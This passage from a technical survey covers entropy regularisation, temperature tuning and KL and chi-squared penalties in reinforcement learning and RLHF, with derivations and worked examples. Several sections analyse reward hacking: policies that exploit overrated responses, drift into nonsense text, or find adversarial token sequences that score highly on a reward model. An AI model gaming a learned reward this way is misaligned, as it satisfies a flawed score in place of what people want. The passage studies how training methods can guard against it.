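L(π, α) = Σ πᵢ rᵢ + α( H(π) − H₀ ), with α ≥ 0.

If a policy meets the constraint, the second term of L is zero or positive, so L is at least as large as the policy's expected reward. The maximum of L over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the best reward under the constraint, whatever the value of α. Minimising over α gives the tightest bound. Because expected reward is linear in the probabilities and entropy is concave, this bound equals the best constrained reward, provided that H₀ is below the maximum entropy, log n.

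For a given α, the term −αH₀ is a constant, and maximising L over π is the familiar maximum-entropy problem. Its solution is the softmax, with a score of α log Z. What remains is a function of α alone:

g(α) = α log Z − αH₀.

The derivative of α log Z is log Z − Σ πᵢ rᵢ/α, which is exactly the entropy of the softmax policy. Hence

g′(α) = H(π) − H₀.

Entropy rises with α, so g has a single minimum, at the temperature where the policy's entropy equals the target. If entropy exceeds the target even as α approaches zero, for example because several responses tie for the highest reward, the minimum is at α = 0.

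With several time steps, Haarnoja and colleagues solve the last step first, insert its value into the step before, and work backwards, which gives each step its own multiplier. The practical algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, drops this dependence on time and trains a single α with the loss

J(α) = E( −α log π(a|s) − αH₀ ).

The slope of this loss is again H(π) − H₀, so gradient descent with step size λ gives the update

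α ← α − λ( H(π) − H₀ ).

α falls when the policy's entropy is above the target and rises when it is below. In theory, the policy should reach its optimum for the current α before each update to α. Soft Actor-Critic instead alternates single gradient steps on the policy and on α. The convergence proofs for this shortcut assume convexity, which neural networks lack, so its justification is how well it works in practice.

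### A worked example

Consider two actions whose rewards differ by Δ, and a target of 0.5 nats. An 80/20 policy has this entropy. The softmax gives odds of exp(Δ/α), and odds of 4 to 1 require

α = Δ / log 4 ≈ 0.72Δ.

| Stage | Reward gap Δ | α | Policy (%) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1.00 | 73 / 27 | 0.58 |
| After tuning | 1 | 0.72 | 80 / 20 | 0.50 |
| Gap doubles | 2 | 0.72 | 94 / 6 | 0.22 |
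| After tuning | 2 | 1.44 | 80 / 20 | 0.50 |

When the gap doubles, the policy first sharpens to 94/6. Its entropy is then below the target, so α rises until it has also doubled, and the policy returns to 80/20.

With a learned reward, the reward gap can double for two reasons. Developers may have refitted the reward model on more careful raters, 88 per cent of whom prefer the first response, compared with 73 per cent of the earlier raters. Or the scores may have become inflated without any new information about what people want. The tuner responds to both changes in the same way. It prevents a meaningless change of scale from sharpening the policy, as would happen at a fixed α, but it also cancels the effect of better evidence.

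Correcting the temperature α takes many updates. Implementations usually adjust log α, which keeps α positive. Haarnoja and colleagues use the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0003. Adam moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate per update when the error keeps the same sign, so α needs about 2,300 updates to double. That is a short time in simulated robotics but longer than many training runs for generative models.

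### The target still needs a value

Automatic tuning replaces the choice of α with the choice of a target entropy, H₀, which does not depend on the scale of the reward. For continuous actions, Haarnoja and colleagues set H₀ to minus the number of action dimensions, so a simulated runner with six motor commands has a target of −6 nats. If each command ranges from −1 to 1, each dimension contributes at most 0.69 nats, and −1 nat is the entropy of a uniform distribution over about 18 per cent of the range. With this rule, Soft Actor-Critic worked well across all their simulated benchmarks without a separate search for α on each.

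The rule is a convention, and discrete actions need a different one. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (Kobayashi, 2023) cites a version for discrete actions that sets the target at 98 per cent of the maximum entropy. With two actions, a policy that meets this target can't favour one by more than about 58/42, and the tuner has to raise α to roughly three times the reward gap between them. If the target is above the maximum, no policy can reach it and α grows without limit.

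A KL penalty already includes an entropy bonus with weight β. If the penalty alone keeps entropy above the target, the tuner reduces α to zero and no longer affects training. A low entropy target may therefore have no effect in a run with a strong KL penalty.

### A minimum that works as an equality

Haarnoja and colleagues set a minimum for entropy but no maximum because they expect the minimum to bind in most cases. When the agent observes the full state, the policy with the highest return is deterministic, so maximising return lowers entropy until it reaches the minimum.

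Kobayashi objects that the standard tuning rule works as an equality constraint. Whenever entropy exceeds the minimum, α falls until entropy returns to the minimum. In simulations of three walking robots, each in two physics simulators, entropy under this rule stayed close to the minimum.

This behaviour is correct for the constrained problem as stated, because entropy above the minimum adds nothing to its objective, so Kobayashi's objection is to the problem itself. Maximum-entropy training is attractive partly because a policy that often acts at random also learns to recover from its mistakes, which is a reason to keep entropy as high as the task allows. A designer who wants only a constant level of noise can add it to a deterministic policy without an entropy term.

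Kobayashi's repair adds a slack variable u(s), a second network's estimate of how far entropy in state s should exceed the minimum:

H(π(·|s)) = H₀ + u(s), with u(s) ≥ 0.

The update for α then uses H₀ + u(s) in place of H₀. While the two sides differ by more than a set tolerance, training adjusts u(s) to close the gap. Once they are within the tolerance, training shrinks u(s) at a rate proportional to α, to test whether the policy can work with less entropy. When α is small, u(s) and the entropy both fall slowly.

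Policies trained this way kept more entropy on average and made smaller movements. Kobayashi trained 24 policies per task and method, then tested each one 100 times while replacing 5 or 20 per cent of its actions with random ones. The modified algorithm earned higher returns than the standard one under this disturbance. Kobayashi calls the disturbances adversarial attacks, but random actions are an easier test than an opponent searching for weaknesses. Without disturbance the results were mixed, and on one of the running tasks return fell as entropy rose. Lowering the minimum entropy H₀ reduced that drop, so the choice of H₀ still matters with the modified algorithm.

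On a real robot arm that had to follow a person's hand movements, the average return was 19.5 with the slack variable and 6.6 without it. The standard deviations were 51 and 72, so this is weak evidence that the slack variable helps.

### One temperature for all states

The same α is used for every state, and the tuner adjusts it according to the average entropy over a batch. This allows entropy to differ between states, as Haarnoja and colleagues intended, but it also means that the entropy in some states affects the α used in all the others.

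If two prompts have two responses each, with reward gaps of 1 and 3, an average entropy of 0.5 nats requires an α of about 1.5. The response probabilities are then 66/34 on the first prompt and 88/12 on the second, so the policy rightly favours the higher-reward response more strongly where the gap is larger. If a reward model error widens the second gap to 30, the tuner raises α to about 13 to restore the average. The second prompt changes only slightly, to 91/9, but the first moves to 52/48, so an inflated score on one prompt has nearly erased a sound preference on the other.

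In text, the need for randomness also varies within a response. Yang and colleagues cite findings that tokens that plan or redirect an argument have higher entropy than those that carry out a step. They conclude that giving every token the same entropy bonus is inefficient, and describe methods that focus on the few tokens where entropy matters most.

### Entropy along the whole path

The tuner also affects the value of future steps. *Regularization of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms with Automatic Temperature Adjustment* (You, 2023) repeats the backward derivation and finds that the value each step passes back to the one before contains α( H(π) − H₀ ), whereas the published algorithm includes only αH(π). The paper adds the missing −αH₀ to the value of every future step.

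You argues that the omission distorts exploration, making the policy too sharp when H₀ is positive and too flat when it is negative. The supporting experiment is a pendulum task run on one random seed. The argument has a gap, because a constant amount per step does not change the best policy when all episodes have the same length.

The term matters when the agent can end an episode. Once entropy has settled at a target of −6, the published algorithm subtracts 6α from the agent's reward for every further step, which favours ending early. With You's correction, this penalty is zero on average because entropy equals the target. The correction closely resembles the one that worked for Yu and colleagues in their five-position chain, where they subtracted the running average of entropy from the future entropy term.

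Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, identify two more problems. First, the learned action values include α in the value of future steps, so each change to α makes them out of date. Second, the tuner measures entropy one step at a time, although an action taken now can lead to states where the policy is much more or less random. The standard rule constrains only average entropy, so their further claim that it imposes the same entropy in every state is overstated.

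Their method trains two value networks. The first estimates future reward and the second, Qₑ, estimates future entropy. Neither contains α, so a change of temperature leaves both valid. The policy maximises future reward plus α times total entropy, and α falls when

−log π(a|s) + Qₑ(s, a)

is above a budget for the whole path and rises when it is below. (The loss for α in the paper has the opposite sign, which would drive entropy away from the budget.) The budget is ρH₀/(1 − γ), where dividing by 1 − γ turns an amount per step into a discounted total and ρ is a scaling factor. The policy can then spend its randomness unevenly along the path. The constraint is still an equality, so Kobayashi's objection applies here too.

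On a simulated humanoid with 17 action dimensions, Zhan and colleagues separated the contributions of the changes, with five runs for each version:

| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Earlier algorithm, ρ = 1 | 10,829 |
| Earlier algorithm, ρ = 20 | 11,455 |
| Separate value networks added | 11,786 |
| Path-level budget added | 12,542 |

More than a third of the total gain came from lowering the target. At ρ = 20, the target averages −20 nats per action dimension, which is the entropy of a uniform distribution two billionths wide. The best version therefore had to be almost deterministic. Zhan and colleagues chose ρ = 20 for two tasks in which robots fall easily and ρ = 1 for the other six. The method controls entropy more precisely, but ρ must still be set for each kind of task.

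### Reward normalisation as a hidden change of temperature

In generative models, the policy update often receives a rescaled reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, generates several responses to each prompt and gives each response the score

A = (r − mean) / s,

where the mean and the standard deviation s come from that group's rewards. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, mention that the division introduces a small bias. If the loss also contains an entropy bonus, the division changes the effective temperature as well. In units of the original reward, it is αs, and it differs from prompt to prompt.

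Suppose a reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 2 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, where all the responses are about equally good. At α = 0.01, the effective temperatures are 0.02 and 0.001. Training sharpens the policy as strongly on the second prompt as on the first, although the score differences there may be only noise in the reward model.

The case of two responses shows how far this can go. If the better response has probability p and leads by Δ, then s = Δ√(p(1 − p)), and the gap after normalisation is

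1 / √(p(1 − p)).

Δ has cancelled, so a lead of 0.01 has the same effect as a lead of 5. The normalised gap is 2 at an even split, 2.5 at 80/20 and 10 at 99/1. The entropy bonus pulls the other way with strength α log(p/(1 − p)), which is only 4.6α at 99/1. For any α below about 1.5, the gap is larger than the pull at every p, and the policy keeps sharpening. In practice, the sharpening stalls when all the responses in a group are the same, because their scores are zero.

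This feedback comes from dividing by the spread of each group. Petrenko and colleagues also describe an algorithm, LOOP, that subtracts the average reward of the other responses but does not divide, so α keeps its meaning. Another option is to normalise once, over many prompts. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of human feedback to language models, Ziegler and colleagues scaled the reward model's outputs to mean 0 and variance 1 on samples from the reference policy. A common scale makes α comparable between reward models and preserves the difference between strong and weak preferences.

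### Schedules and controllers

Ziegler and colleagues also adjusted the KL weight β during training, to hold the divergence D from the reference policy near a chosen value. At each update they computed the relative error

e = (D − D_target) / D_target,

limited it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplied β by 1 + 0.1e. If the policy has drifted too far, β rises, by at most 2 per cent per update. This works much like the entropy tuner, with divergence in place of entropy. It also changes the total weight on entropy, α + β, so in a run that tunes both coefficients each controller disturbs the other.

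*Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* (Baran, Kandemir and Cinbis, 2026) combines a schedule with feedback to set the temperature. Its models generate an image as a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 16,384. The reward adds three scores, which measure how well the image matches its label, how highly a model of human preferences rates it, and how much it helps bring the whole set of images closer to real photographs.

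The schedule raises the entropy coefficient from zero to 0.0022 over the first 5 per cent of training, holds it there, and lowers it along a cosine curve over the last 15 per cent. This is meant to favour exploration while the policy is changing quickly and reward once it has settled. The feedback then multiplies the scheduled value by exp(3e), where the error e is the target entropy minus the current entropy, both as fractions of the maximum. Errors of up to 0.015, or about 0.15 nats, trigger no correction, so the coefficient does not react to small fluctuations. Fixed limits keep the result between 0.00007 and 0.004.

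This correction depends only on the current error and is zero when the error is zero. If the scheduled coefficient is too weak to hold entropy at the target, entropy settles somewhat below the target, at the point where the enlarged coefficient balances the reward. The α of Soft Actor-Critic instead keeps changing as long as any error remains. The image scheme is less precise but responds immediately, which suits runs of only 600 iterations.

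Baran and colleagues compared their scheme with a fixed coefficient and with the schedule alone. Recall, which measures how much of the variety of real images the model covers, was 0.63 with feedback and 0.61 without. The Inception Score, which is higher for sharp, recognisable images, was 216 with feedback and about 226 for both alternatives. Feedback thus moved the model a little towards variety and away from sharpness. The entropy target also favours variety, since Baran and colleagues set it 10 per cent above the entropy of the pretrained model.

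### Adaptive coefficients in language models

Skywork Open Reasoner 1 sets a minimum entropy per token and adjusts the coefficient of the entropy bonus at each training step. In its ablations the minimum is 0.2 nats, about the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 95% and 5%. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the rule, which raises a stored coefficient by a fixed step when entropy is below the minimum and lowers it by the same step otherwise. The loss includes the entropy bonus, weighted by the stored coefficient, only while entropy is below the minimum.

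This differs from Soft Actor-Critic in two ways. First, the coefficient rises by the same amount whatever the size of the shortfall, whether 0.01 nats or 0.1. Second, the bonus disappears as soon as entropy passes the threshold, which guards against the runaway entropy that Shen observed with a constant coefficient. In Soft Actor-Critic, α declines gradually, so the bonus continues in the meantime.

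An entropy threshold in nats does not transfer easily between models. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) finds that entropy at the start of training varies substantially with the base model, the dataset and the sampling temperature. Its method therefore measures the initial entropy of each run and sets the target a chosen percentage below it. Baran and colleagues also set the target relative to the initial entropy, but above it. The difference probably reflects the tasks, since a mathematics problem usually has one correct answer, while many good pictures can fit the same image label.

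The same method applies the entropy bonus only to hard questions, defined as those where the model's success rate is at or below a set threshold. This partly avoids the problem of using a single α for all states, because easy questions no longer receive an unnecessary bonus. However, the method requires a reliable measure of success. With a learned reward, a low score can mean either that the prompt is hard or that the reward model scores good responses too low, and extra exploration is useful only in the first case.

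Shen's method sets an upper limit on entropy as well as a lower one, and adjusts the coefficient to keep entropy between them. It also calculates entropy over a smaller set of tokens, which reduces the bias from the many meaningless continuations but may exclude some useful ones. In the ablation, the adaptive coefficient improved efficiency, scoring about the same as the constant one but with shorter responses.

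Petrenko and colleagues use controllers of this kind to adjust quantities other than the temperature. One method alters the score of each response to steer entropy towards a target, and another adjusts the clipping limits on each policy update. Across their runs, test accuracy rose with the total entropy accumulated during training. Runs that differed in entropy only over the final steps had largely the same accuracy. This is a correlation across algorithms that differ in other respects, but it is consistent with the practice of keeping the coefficient high for most of a run and lowering it near the end.

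## Theory of reward error: when entropy protects against a wrong reward

A maximum-entropy policy spreads its probability over many responses, so an error in one response's score affects only part of its behaviour. Several papers prove a worst-case theorem based on this intuition. The theorem is sound, but it offers little protection against the errors a reward model for text is most likely to make.

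### Entropy as a worst case over rewards

Imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then replaces each learned reward rᵢ with an altered reward r̃ᵢ. Write dᵢ = rᵢ − r̃ᵢ for the cut to response i, so that a negative dᵢ is an increase. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, limit the adversary with a log-sum-exp condition. For a single choice at temperature α, it takes the form

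α log Σ exp(dᵢ/α) ≤ ε.

They work with α = 1 and a constant ε. The argument is simplest at ε = 0. Define qᵢ = exp(dᵢ/α), so that the qᵢ sum to at most one. The average cut under the policy is then

Σ πᵢ dᵢ = α Σ πᵢ log qᵢ.

This sum is largest when q equals π, for the same reason that a KL divergence is never negative. Its value there is −αH(π), and subtracting it from the expected learned reward gives

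min Σ πᵢ r̃ᵢ = Σ πᵢ rᵢ + αH(π).

The right side is the maximum-entropy objective, so maximising reward plus entropy gives the same policy as maximising expected reward against the worst alteration, r̃ᵢ = rᵢ − α log πᵢ. The ε term lowers the worst case by ε for every policy, so increasing it does not change the best policy.

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove a version for any concave objective over any number of steps. They also show that the regularised policy maximises ordinary expected reward under the worst-case reward. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) also equates policy regularisation with uncertainty about the reward, but considers a different set of changes to the reward.

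At ε = 0 the result has an odd feature. Every term in the sum must be at most one, so no dᵢ can be positive and the adversary can only raise rewards. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, point out that such a policy is "robust" only to increases. The set even excludes the original reward, and a higher temperature makes it smaller. They avoid these problems by replacing the entropy term with a KL penalty against the uniform policy, which turns the sum into an average:

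(1/n) Σ exp(dᵢ/α) ≤ 1.

This is the earlier condition with ε = α log n. The best policy does not change, but the set of rewards now includes the original reward, allows some cuts to it and grows with α. The guaranteed reward falls to Σ πᵢ rᵢ − α D(π ‖ uniform).

### Which alterations the set admits

For three responses with learned rewards 2, 1 and 0, the condition gives the following results.

| Alteration | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
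|---|---|---|---|
| First response −0.5, others +0.5 | outside | inside | inside |
| First response −1, others +1 | outside | outside | inside |
| First response −0.5, others unchanged | outside | outside | outside |
| First response −6, others raised by any amount | outside | outside | outside |

The third row matters most for reward models. Lowering the reward of one response pushes the average of the exponentials above one unless the adversary raises the reward of another. The set therefore excludes the simplest kind of error, in which the reward model overrates one response and scores the rest correctly. Even with unlimited increases elsewhere, the cut to a single response must stay below α log 3, which is 0.55, 1.10 and 5.49 at the three temperatures. Doubling α doubles the size of every alteration in the set.

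At α = 1 the best policy gives the three responses with probabilities 67%, 24% and 9%. The worst alteration lowers the first response's reward by 0.69 and raises the others' by 0.31 and 1.31, which makes all three worth 1.31. The policy's expected reward is therefore at least 1.31 under any reward in the set, whereas it can fall to 0.90 for a policy that always gives the first response and to 1.00 for the uniform policy. If the learned reward is right, this protection lowers expected reward by 0.42 compared with always giving the first response.

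Eysenbach and Levine checked the theorem on four simulated control tasks. They scored trained policies on the worst-case reward, r − log π, and only the policies trained with entropy did well. But the average of r − log π is expected reward plus entropy, so the test mostly confirms that the algorithm optimises its own objective. Eysenbach and Levine also stress that robustness requires a relatively large temperature.

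An earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), proves a converse. For any collection of possible rewards, there is a single reward whose maximum-entropy policy performs best in the worst case. That reward is the logarithm of the robust policy, so a designer would have to solve the robust problem before writing down the reward.

### Errors that are rare and errors that are common

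Let X be the amount by which a reward model overrates a response. If X violates the condition, adding a suitable constant C to the true reward restores it, and the guarantee falls by the same constant. For every policy,

expected true reward ≥ expected learned reward − α D(π ‖ uniform) − C,

where C = α log( average of exp(X/α) over all strings ).

The average weights all strings equally, and almost all strings are nonsense. Developers fit reward models to comparisons between fluent responses, so a score for nonsense is an extrapolation. Brekelmans and colleagues' condition for a KL penalty instead weights each string by its probability under the reference policy, so the deduction becomes β log Σ π_ref exp(X/β).

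Suppose a reward model overrates half of all possible strings by 5 units, and the reference policy produces one of those strings one time in a million.

| Coefficient (α or β) | Deduction C, entropy | Deduction C, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.31 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 4.93 | 3.62 |
| 0.01 | 4.99 | 4.86 |

With the entropy term, the deduction is close to the full error at all three coefficients. The KL penalty removes almost all of it at β = 1, but much less at the lower values typical in practice.

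A weak guarantee does not prove that the policy will fail, but the softmax formula shows what the policy does. Suppose there are G good responses with equal scores and B bad ones that the reward model scores Δ higher. The best policy's odds of giving a bad response are

(B/G) exp(Δ/α).

Entropy regularisation protects against a wrong reward when bad responses are rare. With 1,000 good responses, one bad response and Δ = 1, the bad response receives 96 per cent of the probability at α = 0.1 and 0.7 per cent at α = 0.5. Raising α lowers exp(Δ/α) towards one but does not change B/G, the ratio of the number of bad responses to good ones. In free text B is vastly larger than G, so no temperature makes bad responses unlikely. A KL penalty replaces B/G with the ratio of their probabilities under the reference policy, which is small if that policy writes sensible text.

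The counting problem also limits how high α can be. Even with a correct reward, the earlier ten-token example needed α below about 0.064. At that temperature, overrating a string by 5 units multiplies its odds by about e^78. A temperature low enough to produce sensible text is therefore far too low to protect against an error of this size.

### What each term does as the policy drifts

Çağatan and Akgün set the two training rewards side by side. With entropy, a sampled response y earns

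r(x, y) − α log π(y|x),

and with a KL penalty it earns

r(x, y) − β( log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ).

The entropy and KL terms both add more to the reward as the policy's probability for the response shrinks, but only the KL term also penalises text that is improbable under the reference.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) provides a real response to test this on. The paper describes a search for token sequences that score highly on Starling 7B-alpha, an openly available reward model. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for ordinary output from the chat model Llama 2. Llama 2 gives that sequence a log-probability of about −1,340. With both coefficients at 0.05, the terms for this response are as follows.

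| log π(y) | Entropy term | KL term |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | +0.5 | −66.5 |
| −100 | +5 | −62 |
| −1,000 | +50 | −17 |

The reward model already gives the sequence a 1.9-unit advantage. The entropy term adds to that advantage, increasingly so as the policy spreads its probability over more strings. The KL penalty on this response shrinks at the same time, but it still outweighs the reward advantage in every row. It reaches zero only when the policy is no more likely than the reference to produce the sequence.

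The total KL penalty still rises as the policy drifts, because more of its output consists of such strings. Suppose ordinary responses have 100 nats of entropy, and the policy spreads part of its probability evenly over e^600 nonsense strings, each as improbable under the reference as the one above.

| Share of nonsense | Entropy (nats) | Change from entropy term | Change from KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
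| 1% | 105 | +0.25 | −0.37 |
| 10% | 150 | +2.5 | −3.7 |
| 50% | 351 | +12.5 | −18.5 |

The entropy term rewards each further step away from ordinary text, while the KL penalty discourages it. In a run that uses both at these weights, the entropy term cancels about two thirds of the KL penalty. Dividing the entropy term by response length, as Çağatan and Akgün do, makes the bonus smaller but still positive. Their training runs are consistent with this, since entropy rose in the runs that overoptimised.

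The calculation assumes that there are many nonsense strings. If a reward model overrates only one string, a policy that concentrates on it loses entropy, so the entropy term discourages this collapse. But the term encourages drift into a large region of bad text.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Xiao and colleagues prove that the KL penalty distorts preferences even when the reward is right. Kwa and colleagues prove that it can fail completely when the reward is wrong and heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of the reward exceeding a threshold falls more slowly than any exponential as the threshold rises.

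Suppose rewards under the reference policy have a heavy tail, so that a response scores above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy raises that probability to 10/t and otherwise behaves like the reference. Responses above t score 1.5t on average, so expected reward rises by about 15 whatever the value of t. The table shows the KL divergence from the reference for this change and for the same change under an exponential tail, where the original probability is e^(−t) and expected reward rises by about 10.

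| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the penalty shrinks to nothing while the gain stays the same. Replacing 10 with a larger number makes the gain as large as desired. If the extreme scores come from errors, true quality barely changes, because the policy behaves like the reference almost all the time. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

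The entropy term also does little to discourage a policy from moving a small share of its probability to one high-scoring string. Moving a share w lowers the policy's entropy H(π) by at most wH(π). If the entropy is 100 nats and the share is 0.001 per cent, entropy falls by at most 0.001 nats, however high the string's score.

When errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the KL penalty does work. Write the learned reward as V + X, with V the true quality and X the error. The best policy multiplies the reference probabilities by

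exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) exp(X/β).

If X is independent of V under the reference policy, the second factor does not change the distribution of V, so the policy achieves the same true quality as it would with a perfect reward model. If quality has no upper limit, it grows without bound as β falls, as Kwa and colleagues also prove.

Independence is a demanding assumption. They give an example in which V follows a standard normal distribution and the error averages zero at every level of quality, but only responses with V between −1 and 1 have any error at all. Strong optimisation then selects ordinary responses with lucky errors, and average true quality stops at 1 instead of growing. (The paper states a limit of 0, but within the noisy range the optimisation still favours the best responses, which gives 1.)

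To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues measured the score distributions of two open reward models. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, Starling's scores were close to normal and therefore light-tailed. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the evidence on whether Starling's scores were light-tailed was ambiguous. The sequence that scored 2.24 was not extreme enough to cause the catastrophe, because a policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

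Heavy tails are therefore an unlikely explanation for the overoptimisation developers already see. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to errors that depend on quality, but say a stronger search might find heavier tails. They also expect problems when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did, because a policy can then raise its reward by making rare exploits more extreme while barely increasing the divergence. Bounding the reward removes this problem but discards information where true rewards vary enormously, as in stock trading.

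### Chi-squared penalties

Two groups propose replacing or supplementing KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y) − 1.

Chi-squared averages the probability ratio π/π_ref over the policy's outputs, whereas KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. For a 90/10 coin against a fair coin, the two are close: chi-squared is 0.64 and KL is 0.37. They differ enormously when a policy sometimes produces text that the reference almost never produces. For the policy that produces the Starling sequence 1 per cent of the time, KL is 13.35 nats and chi-squared is about e^1,330.

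Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive the penalty from the correlation between learned and true reward. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and let c be their correlation. The learned reward is then c times the true reward plus a remainder that has variance 1 − c² and no correlation with the true reward. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how far a new policy can shift the average of that remainder, which gives

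true gain ≥ (1/c)( learned gain − √((1 − c²) χ²) ).

With c = 0.8, a learned gain of 2 and χ² = 4, true reward must rise by at least 1 standard deviation. If reaching the same learned gain requires χ² = 16, the lower bound is −0.5, so true reward could fall by up to 0.5 standard deviations.

This bound also closes part of the gap that Kwa and colleagues found. In the heavy-tailed example, chi-squared is about 100t, so it rises with the threshold t while KL approaches zero. But the argument requires the reward to have finite variance. If the probability of exceeding t falls as t^(−1.5), the reward has a finite mean but infinite variance, and chi-squared approaches zero too.

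*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same correlation framework and returns to the idea of optimising for a worst case. The lowest true gain consistent with correlation c and learned gain g is

c g − √(1 − c²) √(χ² − g²).

For the two policies above, this gives 1.6 and −0.48, so Laidlaw and colleagues' bound is too pessimistic for the first and nearly exact for the second. Both calculations depend on c, which developers can estimate only by measuring true reward on a sample of the reference policy's output.

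*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) studies the case of limited data. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β can raise a response's probability by a factor of roughly exp(R/β). Adding a chi-squared term lowers this limit to roughly 1 + R/β. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit falls from about 22,000 to about 11.

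The example has four responses and n comparisons. The reference policy gives a safe response, with a true reward of 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), and one of these has a true reward of 1 and the other 0. The fourth response also has a true reward of 0. The comparisons may well include neither rare response, in which case the reward model can mistake the rare response with zero reward for the best one. For n = 100 and a reward model that makes this mistake, the optimal policies are as follows.

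| Policy | Safe response (%) | Overrated response (%) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 40 | 60 | 0.20 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.2 | 83 | 10 | 0.42 |
| KL plus chi-squared, β = 0.1 | 93 | 3 | 0.47 |

At β = 0.1, KL training makes the policy worse than the reference. Tuning β recovers most of the loss at this sample size, but Huang and colleagues prove that the gap between the two methods widens as n grows. Their general guarantee compares the trained policy with any policy whose responses the data cover well. It assumes that the available policies include the optimum of the penalised objective.

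Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. For multi-step tasks, they also changed the penalty to compare how often each policy visits each combination of state and action. A standard penalty compares action probabilities in each state, but small changes in action can add up to very different states. In their simulation of diabetes care, slightly smaller insulin doses eventually took glucose far outside the healthy range. The table gives median true reward over five runs, at each penalty's best coefficient.

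| Training | Glucose control (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on visits | −48.9 | not applicable |
| Chi-squared on visits | −47.6 | not applicable |

In glucose control, nearly all the improvement came from comparing visits, and the choice of divergence made little difference. For a language model that writes one response, the two comparisons are the same. Chi-squared scored 0.13 higher than KL there, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. The language model's "true reward" was the score of a larger reward model, which may share errors with the smaller one. These results support penalising divergence in some form much more strongly than they support choosing chi-squared over KL.

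Long responses also make chi-squared hard to use. If a policy makes each of 200 tokens 10 per cent more likely than the reference does, the probability ratio for the whole response is about 190 million, although its logarithm is only 19. A few samples can then dominate the estimated penalty, and a strict penalty can block harmless changes in style. Huang and colleagues clip extreme values in their training loss.

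Wang and colleagues instead choose the powers in their opinion pool empirically, using a small set of prompts with known correct answers. A power of zero makes the reference uniform, which removes its influence and gives the pure entropy case. The method can also give a misleading reward model little or even negative weight.

Combining several reward models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. In Wang and colleagues' simplified model of two-answer questions, a single reward model might be right 84 per cent of the time. Four such models combined are right 98 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but 90 per cent if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more models cannot raise accuracy above 92 per cent.

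## Theory of exploration: what randomness finds when the reward is learned

If people compare new responses during training, developers can refit the reward model to correct its errors. The policy's randomness partly determines which errors are found. Exploration in RLHF therefore has two purposes. Search finds responses that the current reward model scores highly, and information gathering finds responses for which the model's score is uncertain, so that people can label them.

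### Search with a frozen reward model

In the standard pipeline, developers fit the reward model once and then freeze it. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong et al., 2023) classifies this as offline learning. The policy keeps generating new responses, but nobody labels them, so they can't change the reward model. The policy can only search for responses that score well under the frozen model.

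Suppose a policy produces each of two responses to some prompt once in 10,000 tries, and one is excellent while the other is worthless but overrated by the reward model. In 1,000 samples, the chance of finding each is 9.5 per cent. A flatter policy that makes each ten times as likely raises that chance to 63 per cent. Training against a frozen reward model then reinforces whichever response turns up. If people label the samples, finding the worthless response is useful, because raters reject it and the refitted model scores it lower.

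An error of this kind probably occurred in one of Xiong and colleagues' experiments. A fixed reward model, rather than people, labelled the best of eight sampled responses in each round. After three rounds, the policy won 30.5 per cent of comparisons against a version of GPT-4, but only 24.2 per cent after the benchmark corrected for length. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the reward model favours long responses.

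Search also fails if the policy almost never produces a good response. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for rewards set by a program that checks each response. When every response in a group is wrong, GRPO gives them all a score of zero and the policy stops improving. The failure is harder to notice with a learned reward, because its scores nearly always differ a little, and after normalisation the best-scored of several bad responses still counts as a success.

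Jiang and colleagues also prove that successful search limits entropy. If K responses are correct, M are wrong and the policy is correct with probability C, its entropy is at most

−C log C − (1 − C) log(1 − C) + C log K + (1 − C) log M.

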